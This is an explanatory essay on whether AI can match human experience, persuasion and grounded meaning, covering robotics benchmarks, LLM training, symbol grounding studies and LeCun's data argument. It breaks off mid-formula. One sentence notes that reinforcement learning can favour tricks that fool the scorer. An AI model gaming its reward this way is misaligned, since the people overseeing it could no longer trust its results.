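# Can AI match human experience, persuasion, teamwork and cultural learning?

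## What would it mean for AI to match people?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers disagree about which tasks and which people the definition should cover, and about whether anyone can build such a system. Doubters often point to abilities people get from having a body, talking with others, working in groups and growing up in a culture. Those who expect AGI answer that machines can acquire these abilities or do without them, and that once a machine has a skill, many copies of it can use that skill at the same time.

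Some results from 2026 support each side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, in typed conversations about British policy. The AI systems shifted people's opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, on a scale from 0 to 100.

AI has done less well at housework. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest, software controls a simulated two-armed robot as it carries out complete household tasks. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), written by one of the competing teams, describes tasks ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A run succeeds only if the robot meets every goal of the task within one and a half times the average time people took. The 2026 winner succeeded in 48.2% of its runs,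 according to the official results reproduced in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

That is still a large improvement. The organisers' provisional table for 2025, the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, gives that year's winner 12.4%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 2026 contest had twice as many tasks and a tighter time limit. The team that came second in 2026, He and colleagues, offers a closer comparison. In their own tests on the 50 tasks from the 2025 contest, their system completed 38.1% of runs.

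Trials in real homes support the same conclusion. Figure, a Californian robotics company, sent a humanoid robot into 30 homes from which it had collected no data. The robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels with the corners within an inch of one another, or make a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure gave no partial credit and counted any safety intervention by a person as a failure. The robot passed 56% of its trials. These are the company's own numbers, and Gulf News's *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed.

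### From text prediction to agents

The persuaders that beat the debaters were large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very long calculation whose output depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start of training, the weights produce gibberish. Developers feed the network passages from an enormous body of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the word or fragment that did come next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The program slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats the process on more text.

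Prediction of this kind takes more than grammar. A network cannot reliably finish the sentence "The capital of Peru is" unless its weights somehow hold the fact. In Musser's article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, regards language as special because a system that masters it also gains a much broader capacity. Musser notes that people are different, because someone who loses the use of words through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

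After this stage, a network continues whatever text it receives, which is often not what a user wants. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a scoring system gives each one a reward. The scorer may be a program that checks the result of a mathematics problem, or a second network that imitates human ratings of essays. If two answers out of eight are right, training makes the choices that led to those two more likely next time. Unlike text prediction, which pulls a model towards what people have written, reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, which can include methods nobody wrote down and tricks that fool the scorer.

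Developers usually then freeze the weights, so a model in everyday use reads the conversation so far and continues it without changing its weights.

Developers turn a model into an agent by running it in a loop. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a search engine or a way to run code. The model requests a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step. Larchenko and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, in such a loop to steer the simulated robot. Some of its tools returned observations of the room and others moved the robot. On 14 household tasks, Astra averaged 0.639 on a scale where 1 is a finished task and partial progress earns partial credit. The team's own robot-control network, which had trained on human demonstrations of all 100 tasks, averaged 0.108 on the same 14.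 The team picked those 14 because Astra had already done better on them in trials, so the gap can't be generalized to the other 86. It does show that a model built on text prediction can sometimes steer a robot through a chore when a network trained for the purpose cannot.

### Three meanings of "experience"

The complaint that AI lacks human experience can mean several things, and a reply to one of them may leave the others untouched.

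Experience can mean sensory contact with the world, such as seeing a cup or feeling its weight, whereas a text-only model has just processed sentences about cups. Robots have some sensory contact through their cameras and joints, and they can also draw on data about people's experience. The company Figure first trained its home robot's network on a large collection of data about human behaviour. Infobae reports that a network with this first stage passed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a network without it, when everything else was held fixed.

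Experience can also mean learning from the results of one's own actions, as a child does after tipping a glass too far. Reinforcement learning works this way during training. Once its weights are frozen, a model can still carry over a record of earlier attempts. Larchenko and colleagues let Astra practise a task, then started every scored run from a frozen copy of that practice session. If the record is deleted, the model loses the benefit. Whether this counts as learning depends on how lasting and how widely usable one thinks learned knowledge has to be.

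Felt experience, which philosophers describe by saying there is something it is like to taste coffee or to be embarrassed, is a separate matter. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that some people who talk about AGI are really asking whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. Experiments on persuasion, robotics or teamwork measure what a system does. They can show whether it uses sensory data and improves through its own attempts, but they do not settle whether it feels anything. A robot that folded every towel correctly might feel nothing. Some doubters hold that certain abilities require feeling. They can name a task that an unfeeling machine should fail, and experimenters can at least test whether machines fail it.

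### Which people, which tasks, and does the method count?

Whether AI matches people depends partly on which people it is compared with. The choice matters a great deal in housework, where even an average adult is a hard standard for a robot to meet, but hardly at all in typed persuasion, where the AI systems beat both ordinary members of the public and elite debaters. Requiring a general system to match experts is more demanding than it sounds. No one is an expert in law, surgery and plumbing together, so a system that equalled the best specialist in every field would surpass every person who has ever lived. Musser treats ability and generality separately, describing a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first LLMs as general but barely articulate. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who championed AGI when the idea was unfashionable, told him that "the human level is an arbitrary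 point".

Matching an institution is yet another standard. An aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner, though none of its employees could do so alone. That ability depends partly on how the firm divides and checks the work and keeps records as people come and go. An AI system might match each engineer individually but still fall short of the firm if its copies coordinated badly.

Reliability matters under any of these standards. He et al. ran their robot system many times with different settings and took its best result on each test case. On that generous count, it completed 79.5% of the cases, about twice its normal rate. So the system can do many tasks that it can't do reliably, whereas an adult who can make a bed can generally do it again the next day.

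Another question is whether physical tasks count. One argument for excluding them is that robots lack good hands and batteries, which has little to do with intelligence. The BEHAVIOR results weaken that argument. People operating the same simulated robot by remote control recorded 200 demonstrations of each of the 100 tasks, so the body was adequate and the software controlling it fell short. Rivière and Denain (2026) reach a compatible view of real robots in *Where Autonomy Works*, their February review. They identify the main bottleneck as transfer, meaning the ability to cope with new objects and rooms without extensive retraining. They judged that laundry folding and bedroom tidying worked reasonably well in the laboratory. Cooking was at an early research stage, and no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. Someone who cares only about work done at a computer can leave out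 physical tasks, but should then say "cognitive work" and not "everything people do".

The last choice is whether a machine must reach its results the way people do. He and colleagues describe another team's system in which Astra completed 37% of the 100 household tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparation and execution together took more than 70 million tokens (the word fragments an LLM reads and writes) and more than 400 minutes per task, while the human demonstrations averaged just under six minutes. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects in general to systems that need so many resources. A truly intelligent system, he told Musser, should not have to read the entire internet; it would read far less than people do and learn better from it.

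How much that objection matters depends on what one wants to know. An employer or a regulator cares mostly about what a system accomplishes and at what cost. Anyone trying to predict where it will fail also has to consider its method, because a system that matches human results by a different method is likely to fail in situations where people do not.

### Possible, on the way, or already here

People arguing about AGI often shift between three claims. The first is that human-level AI is possible in principle. The second is that present methods, roughly those described above with more computing power and refinement, will reach it. The third and boldest is that it already exists.

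People combine them in different ways. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because LLMs could already do things their developers had not directly trained them to do. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that Astra might be AGI or close to it. Goertzel has long expected machines to overtake people, so he accepts that human-level AI is possible. But he finds that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

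Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. A robot that drops the towels is evidence against the claim that AGI exists already, if the definition includes physical tasks, but it doesn't show whether a future machine could fold them. The rise in BEHAVIOR scores between 2025 and 2026 is relevant to whether present methods will lead to AGI, though the trend covers only two contests with different rules, and the gains might stop before robots become dependable. A list of current failures can't show that human-level AI is impossible, because that would take an argument covering every machine anyone could build. But if AGI exists already, then it is possible and present methods have reached it.

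### What scale adds

A machine that only equals one competent person at some job would still differ from that person in ways that matter for its effects.

An AI model can run in many copies at once. During the official BEHAVIOR test, the system built by He and colleagues served requests from 100 evaluation runs at the same time. Starting another copy of a model takes computing power and electricity rather than the years needed to train another human worker. AI can also respond faster than people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second.

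Copies of a model can also share what one of them has gained, whereas people who are taught a skill must each practice it themselves. When developers improve a model's weights, every copy that runs on the new weights has the improvement without repeating the training. Astra's practice on the household tasks could be shared without changing the weights, because any number of runs could start from the same practice session.

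However, what a model works out in one conversation stays there until someone saves it for other copies or trains on it. Copies also have the same faults, so an error that one human worker in a thousand would make may appear in all thousand copies. Software costs little to duplicate, but physical work also requires a body for each additional robot, and Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's humanoid at $130,000.

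## Can a system that has never seen or touched anything know what words mean?

A child usually learns the word "cup" with a cup nearby, while a text-only LLM learns it from other words. Many people who doubt that AI can match human understanding think the LLM therefore lacks grounding, the essential link between a word and the things, sensations or actions it refers to.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this worry its name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition contains more unknown words, which the learner has to look up in turn. An adult who speaks another language might work out the meanings, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, because she already knows what people tend to write about. In Harnad's harder case, the learner has no first language and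 would go from one definition to the next forever, finding only more symbols.

A learner needs direct experience of only some of the things it has words for. In Harnad's example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description and pick one out on first sight. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2016) estimated how many words a learner would have to get from outside the dictionary. They treated dictionaries as networks, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines, and found that the smallest set of words from which a reader could work out all the rest was about 1% of the dictionary. On Harnad's view, an LLM has a vast structure of definitions and descriptions but lacks the small set of words learned through direct experience.

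Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, still holds that ChatGPT does not understand what it writes, though he admits that its abilities surprised him. He calls learning a word from a description, as in the zebra example, indirect grounding, and argues that it depends on direct grounding through the senses and the body. The grounding problem arises only for words that refer to something, since one can point to a cat but not to an "if". Harnad traces the problem back to the Chinese room, John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules. He treats it as separate from the question of whether a machine feels anything. In his view, a robot that could talk, see and handle things as people do would have grounded words, but how or why it might also feel something would remain unexplained.

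### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, used this point to criticize language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate desert islands who chat through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus listens in on the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is brilliant at finding statistical patterns. After listening for a long time, it cuts the cable and starts answering one islander in the other's place.

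The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one, the octopus can give a passable reply using the sort of praise it has heard before. Then a bear attacks, and the islander, who has only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

The story relies on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a set of pairs, *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, where *E* contains the expressions of a language and *I* contains the intents that speakers use them to convey. Those intents are usually about something outside language. Text gives a learner many expressions but no intents, so on this account no amount of text is enough to learn *M*.

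The story also implies a prediction that has held up poorly. In an appendix, Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, and its replies were useless. Current LLMs give sensible advice about bears. A defender can fairly answer that these LLMs were trained on survival guides, while the octopus had overheard only two people. But this answer changes the claim from one about learning from text alone to one about situations unlike anything people have written about, and an LLM meets far fewer of those than the octopus did.

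The claim about meaning is harder to refute, because no performance could count against it. According to the claim, a system that learns only from expressions (*E*) has not learned their meaning (*M*), however well it answers. The claim's weak point is its premise that text contains no information about what its authors meant or the world they wrote about.

### Colour without sight

Studies of people blind from birth can test how much language conveys about something a person has never sensed. Marina Bedny, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, has run several. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny asked 20 blind adults and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The groups agreed substantially on everything except colour.

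That exception is odd, because colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering what others told them, they should have known colour best. Their errors suggest that they instead worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. For example, they thought bats had skin like other mammals but a shape like birds.

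In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Kim, Aheimer, Bedny and colleagues found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars. They also drew similar conclusions about invented objects and gave similar explanations. Blind people had apparently learned from conversation why things have the colours they do more reliably than which colours those are.

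These results rule out the simplest version of the grounding argument, that nobody can know much about a sensory property without the sense in question. They don't show that a learner could do without senses altogether. A blind adult has peeled bananas, felt the sun and waited at crossings, so she has a base of words learned directly from experience, as Harnad requires.

Text is also less cut off from the world than the Chinese dictionary suggests. People write that snow is dazzling because snow reflects light, and they mention neighbouring towns together partly because the towns are close. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues looked for such traces by comparing how text-trained models arrange colour words with a chart of how similar the colours look to people. They found a partial match. In *Language Models Represent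 Space and Time* (2024), Gurnee and Tegmark recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of places from an LLM's internal activity.

### Measuring how people and models arrange words

A text-only LLM is a cleaner test than a blind person, because it has no senses at all. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used LLMs for this reason in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. People and models score each word on several dimensions, such as how strongly one experiences the thing by taste or by smell. Each word is then treated as a point in a space with one axis per dimension, and the distance between two points shows how different the two words are. Finally, the researchers check whether the model's distances follow the same pattern as the human ones.

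The example below shows the calculation with three words. Each word has invented ratings from 0 to 5 for taste, smell and sight, in that order.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 5, 3, 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 3 |
| Noodles | 5, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Roses | 0, 5, 4 | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 3 |
| Distance, pasta to noodles | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| Distance, pasta to roses | 5.5 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
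| Distance, noodles to roses | 5.9 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

The distance between two words is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on each dimension. For people, pasta and roses are √(5² + 2² + 1²) = √30 ≈ 5.5 apart.

The comparison then uses only the order of the distances. Model A has the same order as people, with pasta and noodles closest and noodles and roses furthest apart, so it scores a perfect 1 even though most of its ratings differ from theirs. In model B, pasta and roses are closest. Its score comes from Spearman's formula, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of distances and *d* is the difference between the human and model ranks of each distance. People rank the three distances 1, 2, 3 and model B ranks them 3, 1, 2. Ignoring signs, the differences are 2, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 6, so the score is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. A score of 0 would mean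 no relation between the two orders.

### Strong on feelings, weak on movement

Xu and colleagues compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections. In one, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture they were. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experienced each thing through six senses (including sensation inside the body) and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hands or the torso. The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose ratings date from mid-2023, and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

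When the researchers used the original sensory and motor questions, the model kept replying that it had no body and could not experience anything, so they had to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing instead. The models' answers were therefore descriptions of people's experience.

The models agreed with people most on the non-sensory features. The researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as those people agreed with one another. GPT-4 met that standard on all seven non-sensory features, four of the six senses and two of the five body parts. GPT-3.5 met it on four non-sensory features, Gemini on three and PaLM on two, but none of these three met it for any sense or body part.

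The distance method gave similar results, with one difference between the companies' models. For OpenAI's models, agreement dropped only slightly from non-sensory to sensory features, then steeply for movement features. For Google's models, agreement was about equally poor for sensory and movement features.

Xu and colleagues suggest that movement may be hard because people seldom describe it in writing, or because knowledge of movement depends on having a body in a way that knowledge of colour does not. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. Fuller descriptions could help a text-only model if the problem is that writers leave movement out, but they would help much less if the knowledge requires a body.

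GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained on text alone. The models trained on images came closer to people, especially on features related to sight. How closely a feature was tied to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. GPT-4 also improved on touch, perhaps because images show something of how objects feel. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and outsiders know little about how OpenAI trained either model, so the link to image training is only a correlation.

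### Can a model learn the ratings?

If a model's ratings are poor, developers can train it on better ones. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a narrow set of examples, in this case human ratings of how strongly words relate to the senses and to movement. The English training set had 2,358 words. On an evaluation set of 1,572 words, which gives more than 1.2 million distances between pairs of words, the model's score rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

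Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for sight had almost no relation to human ratings, with a correlation of −0.08. The model accepts images as well as text, so image training evidently does not guarantee good visual ratings. For the word "shouter", the model at first gave fairly similar ratings across the different senses and types of movement. After fine-tuning, its ratings were highest for hearing and mouth movements, as people's are.

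Whether this counts as grounding is doubtful. The extra training included no sounds, pictures or touch. The model learned to produce numbers similar to those people had given by drawing on their own experience. The researchers also trained a version on a question-answering task, but its ratings improved only slightly, and on 5 of the 11 features they were no better than the original model's. If training had given the model a better idea of what shouting is like, the format of the task should have mattered less.

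Still, the model did more than memorise a list, because training on ratings in one language improved its scores in the other. Dutch ratings alone raised the English score to 0.577, and English ratings raised the Dutch score from 0.125 to 0.641. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet training on them also raised the English score for movement from 0.105 to 0.345.

A plausible explanation is that the model had already learned much from text about what people hear, taste and handle, and that fine-tuning taught it to express this as ratings. A couple of thousand words seem too few to teach the sensory side of a vocabulary from scratch. If so, Wu and colleagues showed that a poor score can understate what a model has learned, but they did not ground the model. Their result is also a reason to be careful with the low sensory scores from 2023.

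### Rating words and describing them freely

The way researchers ask matters even more with abstract words such as "justice". People still connect such words to experience. Someone asked what "art" brings to mind might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested whether 21 LLMs do the same.

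In the main experiment, each model listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers used another LLM to sort the answers into four groups: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and plain associations between words. The share of answers in each group gave every noun a profile, for instance half word associations and a quarter emotions. The researchers correlated these profiles with those from people who had done the same exercise.

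The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while the researchers estimate that two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave far more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions and inner states far less. Larger models were not reliably better, and models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Translation might explain a little of the gap, because the nouns came from a German study. But a second experiment, with different words and a different way of sorting the answers, gave almost the same result, with 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. The LLM used to sort the answers does not seem to have caused the gap either, because the average correlation changed by only 0.014 when the researchers sorted three leading models' answers by hand.

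The same 21 models then rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including colour, emotion, morality and time. The best model now reached about 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and this time larger models did better.

So the models have much of the relevant information and can use it when a question names the dimension. Without that prompt, they describe abstract words differently from people. A person asked about justice may remember being cheated. An LLM has no such memory, and it has also been trained heavily to write encyclopaedia-like explanations. Either could explain why the models list many related words and few feelings, and the experiment does not separate the two.

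Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two small Gemma models from Google. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler components that researchers can study one at a time. For most dimensions, they found a component whose activity correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Artificially strengthening a component connected with social life made the smaller model list 14.7% more social properties. The network therefore contained information that could affect its answers, but this information did not normally affect them in the way it affects people's answers.

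The researchers doubt that more scale or better text training will close the gap. They have some evidence about scale, since the listing scores did not rise with model size. Their doubt about training is harder to defend, because fine-tuning on human ratings of just over 2,000 words greatly changed GPT-4o-mini's scores, and fine-tuning on human lists might do the same for the listing scores. A model trained that way would mention awe and injustice more often, but we still wouldn't know whether it had acquired human concepts or learned to answer as people do.

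### Borrowed grounding

LLMs may rely on grounding that people have already done. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) formalize this idea in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. A person has a relation *x*: *H* → *W*, which links her state of knowledge, *H*, to the states of the world, *W*, that fit her experience. An LLM has no such relation. It produces symbols in response to a person's prompt, and a person reads them as a claim about the world. For any question, let *P*<sub>human</sub> be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and *P*<sub>AI</sub> the set that readers take from the LLM's answer. The answer is sound if *P*<sub>AI</sub> ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>. People call any claim in *P*<sub>AI</sub> that is outside *P*<sub>human</sub> a hallucination, as when Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that the airline did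 not have.

This account fits the weak results for movement, since an LLM can learn little about things people rarely write down. It also explains why a system with no senses can write well about snow, because it learned from millions of authors who had seen it.

But people also learn from what others say and write. Most of those who know that Paris is the capital of France read it or heard it from someone, and Floridi and colleagues count reading as an ordinary way to learn it. People differ from a system trained only on text because they learned a base of words directly and built their other knowledge on it. It isn't obvious that only a human body could supply that base. Floridi and colleagues grant that robots and image-trained systems show better links between words and actions, but object that these systems process digital representations of sensor data. The human brain also relies on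 signals, which nerves send it when a person sees or touches snow.

### Grounding inside the network

Floridi and colleagues base their argument on how an LLM gets its data. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, thinks it is too early to rule anything out on those grounds. She argues that researchers can infer little about a system's abilities from its successes and failures until they have examined what happens inside it. She defends the minority view that training on text alone can capture the essential parts of linguistic meaning, though she also points out that children don't learn language by reading the internet.

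In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) at the universities of Michigan and Waterloo have since watched something like grounding develop inside small networks. They started with transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes on what was going on. They gave each word two unrelated code numbers, one for when it appeared in the notes and another for when somebody said it. The "book" in the note "takes book from mother" therefore started out with no more connection to a spoken "book" than to a spoken "horse". Any connection had to come from training, which consisted only of predicting what came next.

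The researchers then tested 100 common nouns. They gave the network a scene that mentioned a book, or the same scene with a toy in its place, followed by a child's words "I love this". They then measured the network's surprisal for the spoken word "book", −ln(*p*), which is also the penalty used in training. As training went on, a matching scene lowered the surprisal more and more. At first the effect was largest for words whose scene and spoken versions often appeared near each other in the transcripts. Later the effect kept growing while its link to co-occurrence weakened, so co-occurrence alone could not explain all of it.

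The connection depended on certain attention heads, which are parts of a network that carry information from one position in a text to another. These heads were in the middle layers and carried information from the object in the scene to the point where the network predicted the spoken word. Switching them off raised the average surprise from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves the probability of the right word. Switching off the same number of other, randomly chosen heads made almost no difference.

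However, the "scene" in this experiment was itself text. The network had connected one set of symbols to another, as Harnad's dictionary learner does, and the researchers accept that the result can be described as symbol binding. They repeated the test with photographs, using a vision network that had never trained on text to turn each picture into numbers. The effect was smaller, and it again depended on heads in the middle layers. So a network can learn to connect words with pictures without being trained specifically to do so, but it still needs the pictures.

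### Is the pattern enough?

Another reply to Harnad is that a system might learn what words mean by following definitions from one word to the next, if meaning lies mostly in how concepts relate to one another. Piantadosi and Hill defended a view of this kind in 2022. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for it. The researchers gave LLMs descriptions, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and asked for the word. Meta's LLaMA3-70B was right 79.5% of the time after one worked example and 89.5% after 24.

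The team then used the network's internal activity as it processed the descriptions to predict human judgements. On a standard test of how similar two words are, its scores had a correlation of 0.776 with people's, against 0.464 for an older method that gives every word one fixed position. People had also looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. The model's activity predicted their choice in 52.4% of cases, compared with a third for guessing. That is far from perfect, but it is notable because people had made these judgements by eye.

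Other evidence comes from studies, reviewed by Ramidi and Scharp (2026) in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, in which separate systems for text, images, sound and brain recordings arrange the same things in similar ways. In one, Schnaus and colleagues labelled photographs without any labelled examples, by matching the pattern of distances among pictures to the pattern of distances among words. They chose the right category out of ten for 51.1% of the pictures, compared with 10% expected by chance.

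It is a bit like having a map with no place names and a list of distances between named towns. With enough towns, the names will fit on the map in only one way. If words and things share a pattern like this, then text contains more of what Bender and Koller called *I* than they allowed. Floridi and colleagues reply that human concepts get their relations from the senses and social life, and that an LLM has only an indirect trace of them. Ramidi and Scharp caution instead that the match might come from how researchers build such systems, how human brains work, or the fact that people on Earth produced all of the text and photographs.

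A plainer difficulty is that someone has to supply the map. Schnaus and colleagues had a set of pictures to match the words to, while a text-only model has only the list of distances. Knowing a few matches in advance helps a great deal, though. Ramidi and Scharp describe a simulation by Aho and colleagues in which a program had to match two new words to two new pictures. It was right about 80% of the time when it already knew the pictures for about 21 other words, and about 90% of the time when it knew 83. This is close to what Harnad's zebra example would suggest. A text-only model starts with no such matches, but a model trained on captioned photographs has a very large number.

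## Can machines learn about the physical world as a child does?

A machine can learn from captioned photographs to connect the word "cup" with what a cup looks like. A child has also watched cups tip, spill and break, and has usually made some of this happen. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks AI needs this kind of knowledge and that text doesn't provide enough of it. He left Meta after 12 years for his new company, AMI Labs, which builds systems that learn from video and other sensory data. According to Brown University (2026), the company has raised more than $1 billion, and LeCun calls the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

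His best-known argument is a calculation, and Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, gives his latest figures. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and LeCun allows one byte per second for each fibre. The total is

57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes.

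He estimates that the text used to train a large LLM is also about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, and says a person would need about 400,000 years to read it. That is about right at 250 words a minute for seven or eight hours every day. So a child takes in about as much data through the eyes in four years as an LLM gets from nearly everything people have put online.

### Does the number of bytes matter?

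The calculation measures how much data reaches the brain, not how much a child can learn from it. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and a toddler may see the same kitchen every morning for years. As a rough comparison, compressed high-definition video streamed at 5 million bits per second takes up 2.25 billion bytes an hour, so 16,000 hours would take up 3.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, about a third of LeCun's total. But video compression mostly removes repetition between neighbouring frames and leaves the repetition from one day to the next. Text is repetitive too, though people tend to write down what they think is worth telling.

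The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* accepts that visual data are redundant but says they contain a lot of information about how the world works. This argument has some merit, because a learner can practise predicting where a ball will go only if its path so far gives some clue, and the same kind of regularity makes video redundant.

Blind children are a bigger problem for the argument. A child blind from birth gets no visual data yet learns to talk and reason, and the blind adults in Bedny's studies understood a good deal even about colour. Sight therefore can't be necessary for most of what a four-year-old knows. LeCun could reply that a blind child still drops things, bumps into them and feels their weight. That is reasonable, but it relies on touch and action instead of the 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of visual data.

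A large amount of video isn't enough either. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a project that included LeCun, trained a network on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. A robot using the network still failed to pick up a box in three-quarters of its attempts. The calculation also doesn't show that LLMs are a dead end for physical tasks, since GPT-6 Astra can already steer a simulated robot through some chores.

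### Language from a child-sized supply

Children clearly need far less language than LLMs do. The LLM's 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of text is about 17 trillion words, at six bytes per word. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest since 2023, limits its main English entries to 10 million or 100 million words, amounts meant to be realistic for a child. Even the larger limit is about 170,000 times smaller than the LLM's total. Entrants may repeat the text up to ten times and use as much computing power as they like, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026).

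*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that used 61 hours of video from a camera a boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking hours. The researchers trained a network to match each frame with the words someone was saying at the time. Given a word and four pictures from the boy's recordings, the network chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had learned some common nouns from a small sample of one child's everyday experience, though, unlike an infant, it relied on the researchers to transcribe the speech.

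Models in the latest BabyLM contest score well on grammar. One standard test uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single detail and checks whether the model gives the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) lists the best scores on the contest's leaderboard in early May: 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. The English model was trained on up to 100 million words and the other two on 50 million.

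Some of this progress comes from changing the training text. Edman and Fraser's model (*Qwenfant*, 2026) led the contest's multilingual track at the time of submission, scoring 11 points above their baseline. One of their improvements was to have an LLM summarise and translate the training text. The model stayed within the word limit, but those words came from an LLM trained on vastly more text. Edman and Fraser also note that training on speech addressed to children, the most realistic material, has lowered scores on standard tests.

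*Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but they gained less in word meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on artificial text. Results also varied a lot depending on which child's data a model was trained on. The models were probably weak in these areas because adults seldom tell a toddler what both of them can see. This supports LeCun's broader point, since the child must be learning those things some other way.

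### Predicting what is hidden

LeCun's alternative to text prediction is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, here a piece of a picture or video. Researchers first used the method on still images and then on video (*V-JEPA Policy*, 2026).

V-JEPA 2 learns from video without labels. The training program cuts a short clip into small blocks and hides some of them. One network, the encoder, turns the visible blocks into embeddings. A second network, the predictor, receives these embeddings along with the positions of the hidden blocks, and outputs its prediction of the missing embeddings. A separate copy of the encoder processes the complete clip to supply the right answers. The program then computes the penalty

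‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − *Ē*(*y*)‖<sub>1</sub>

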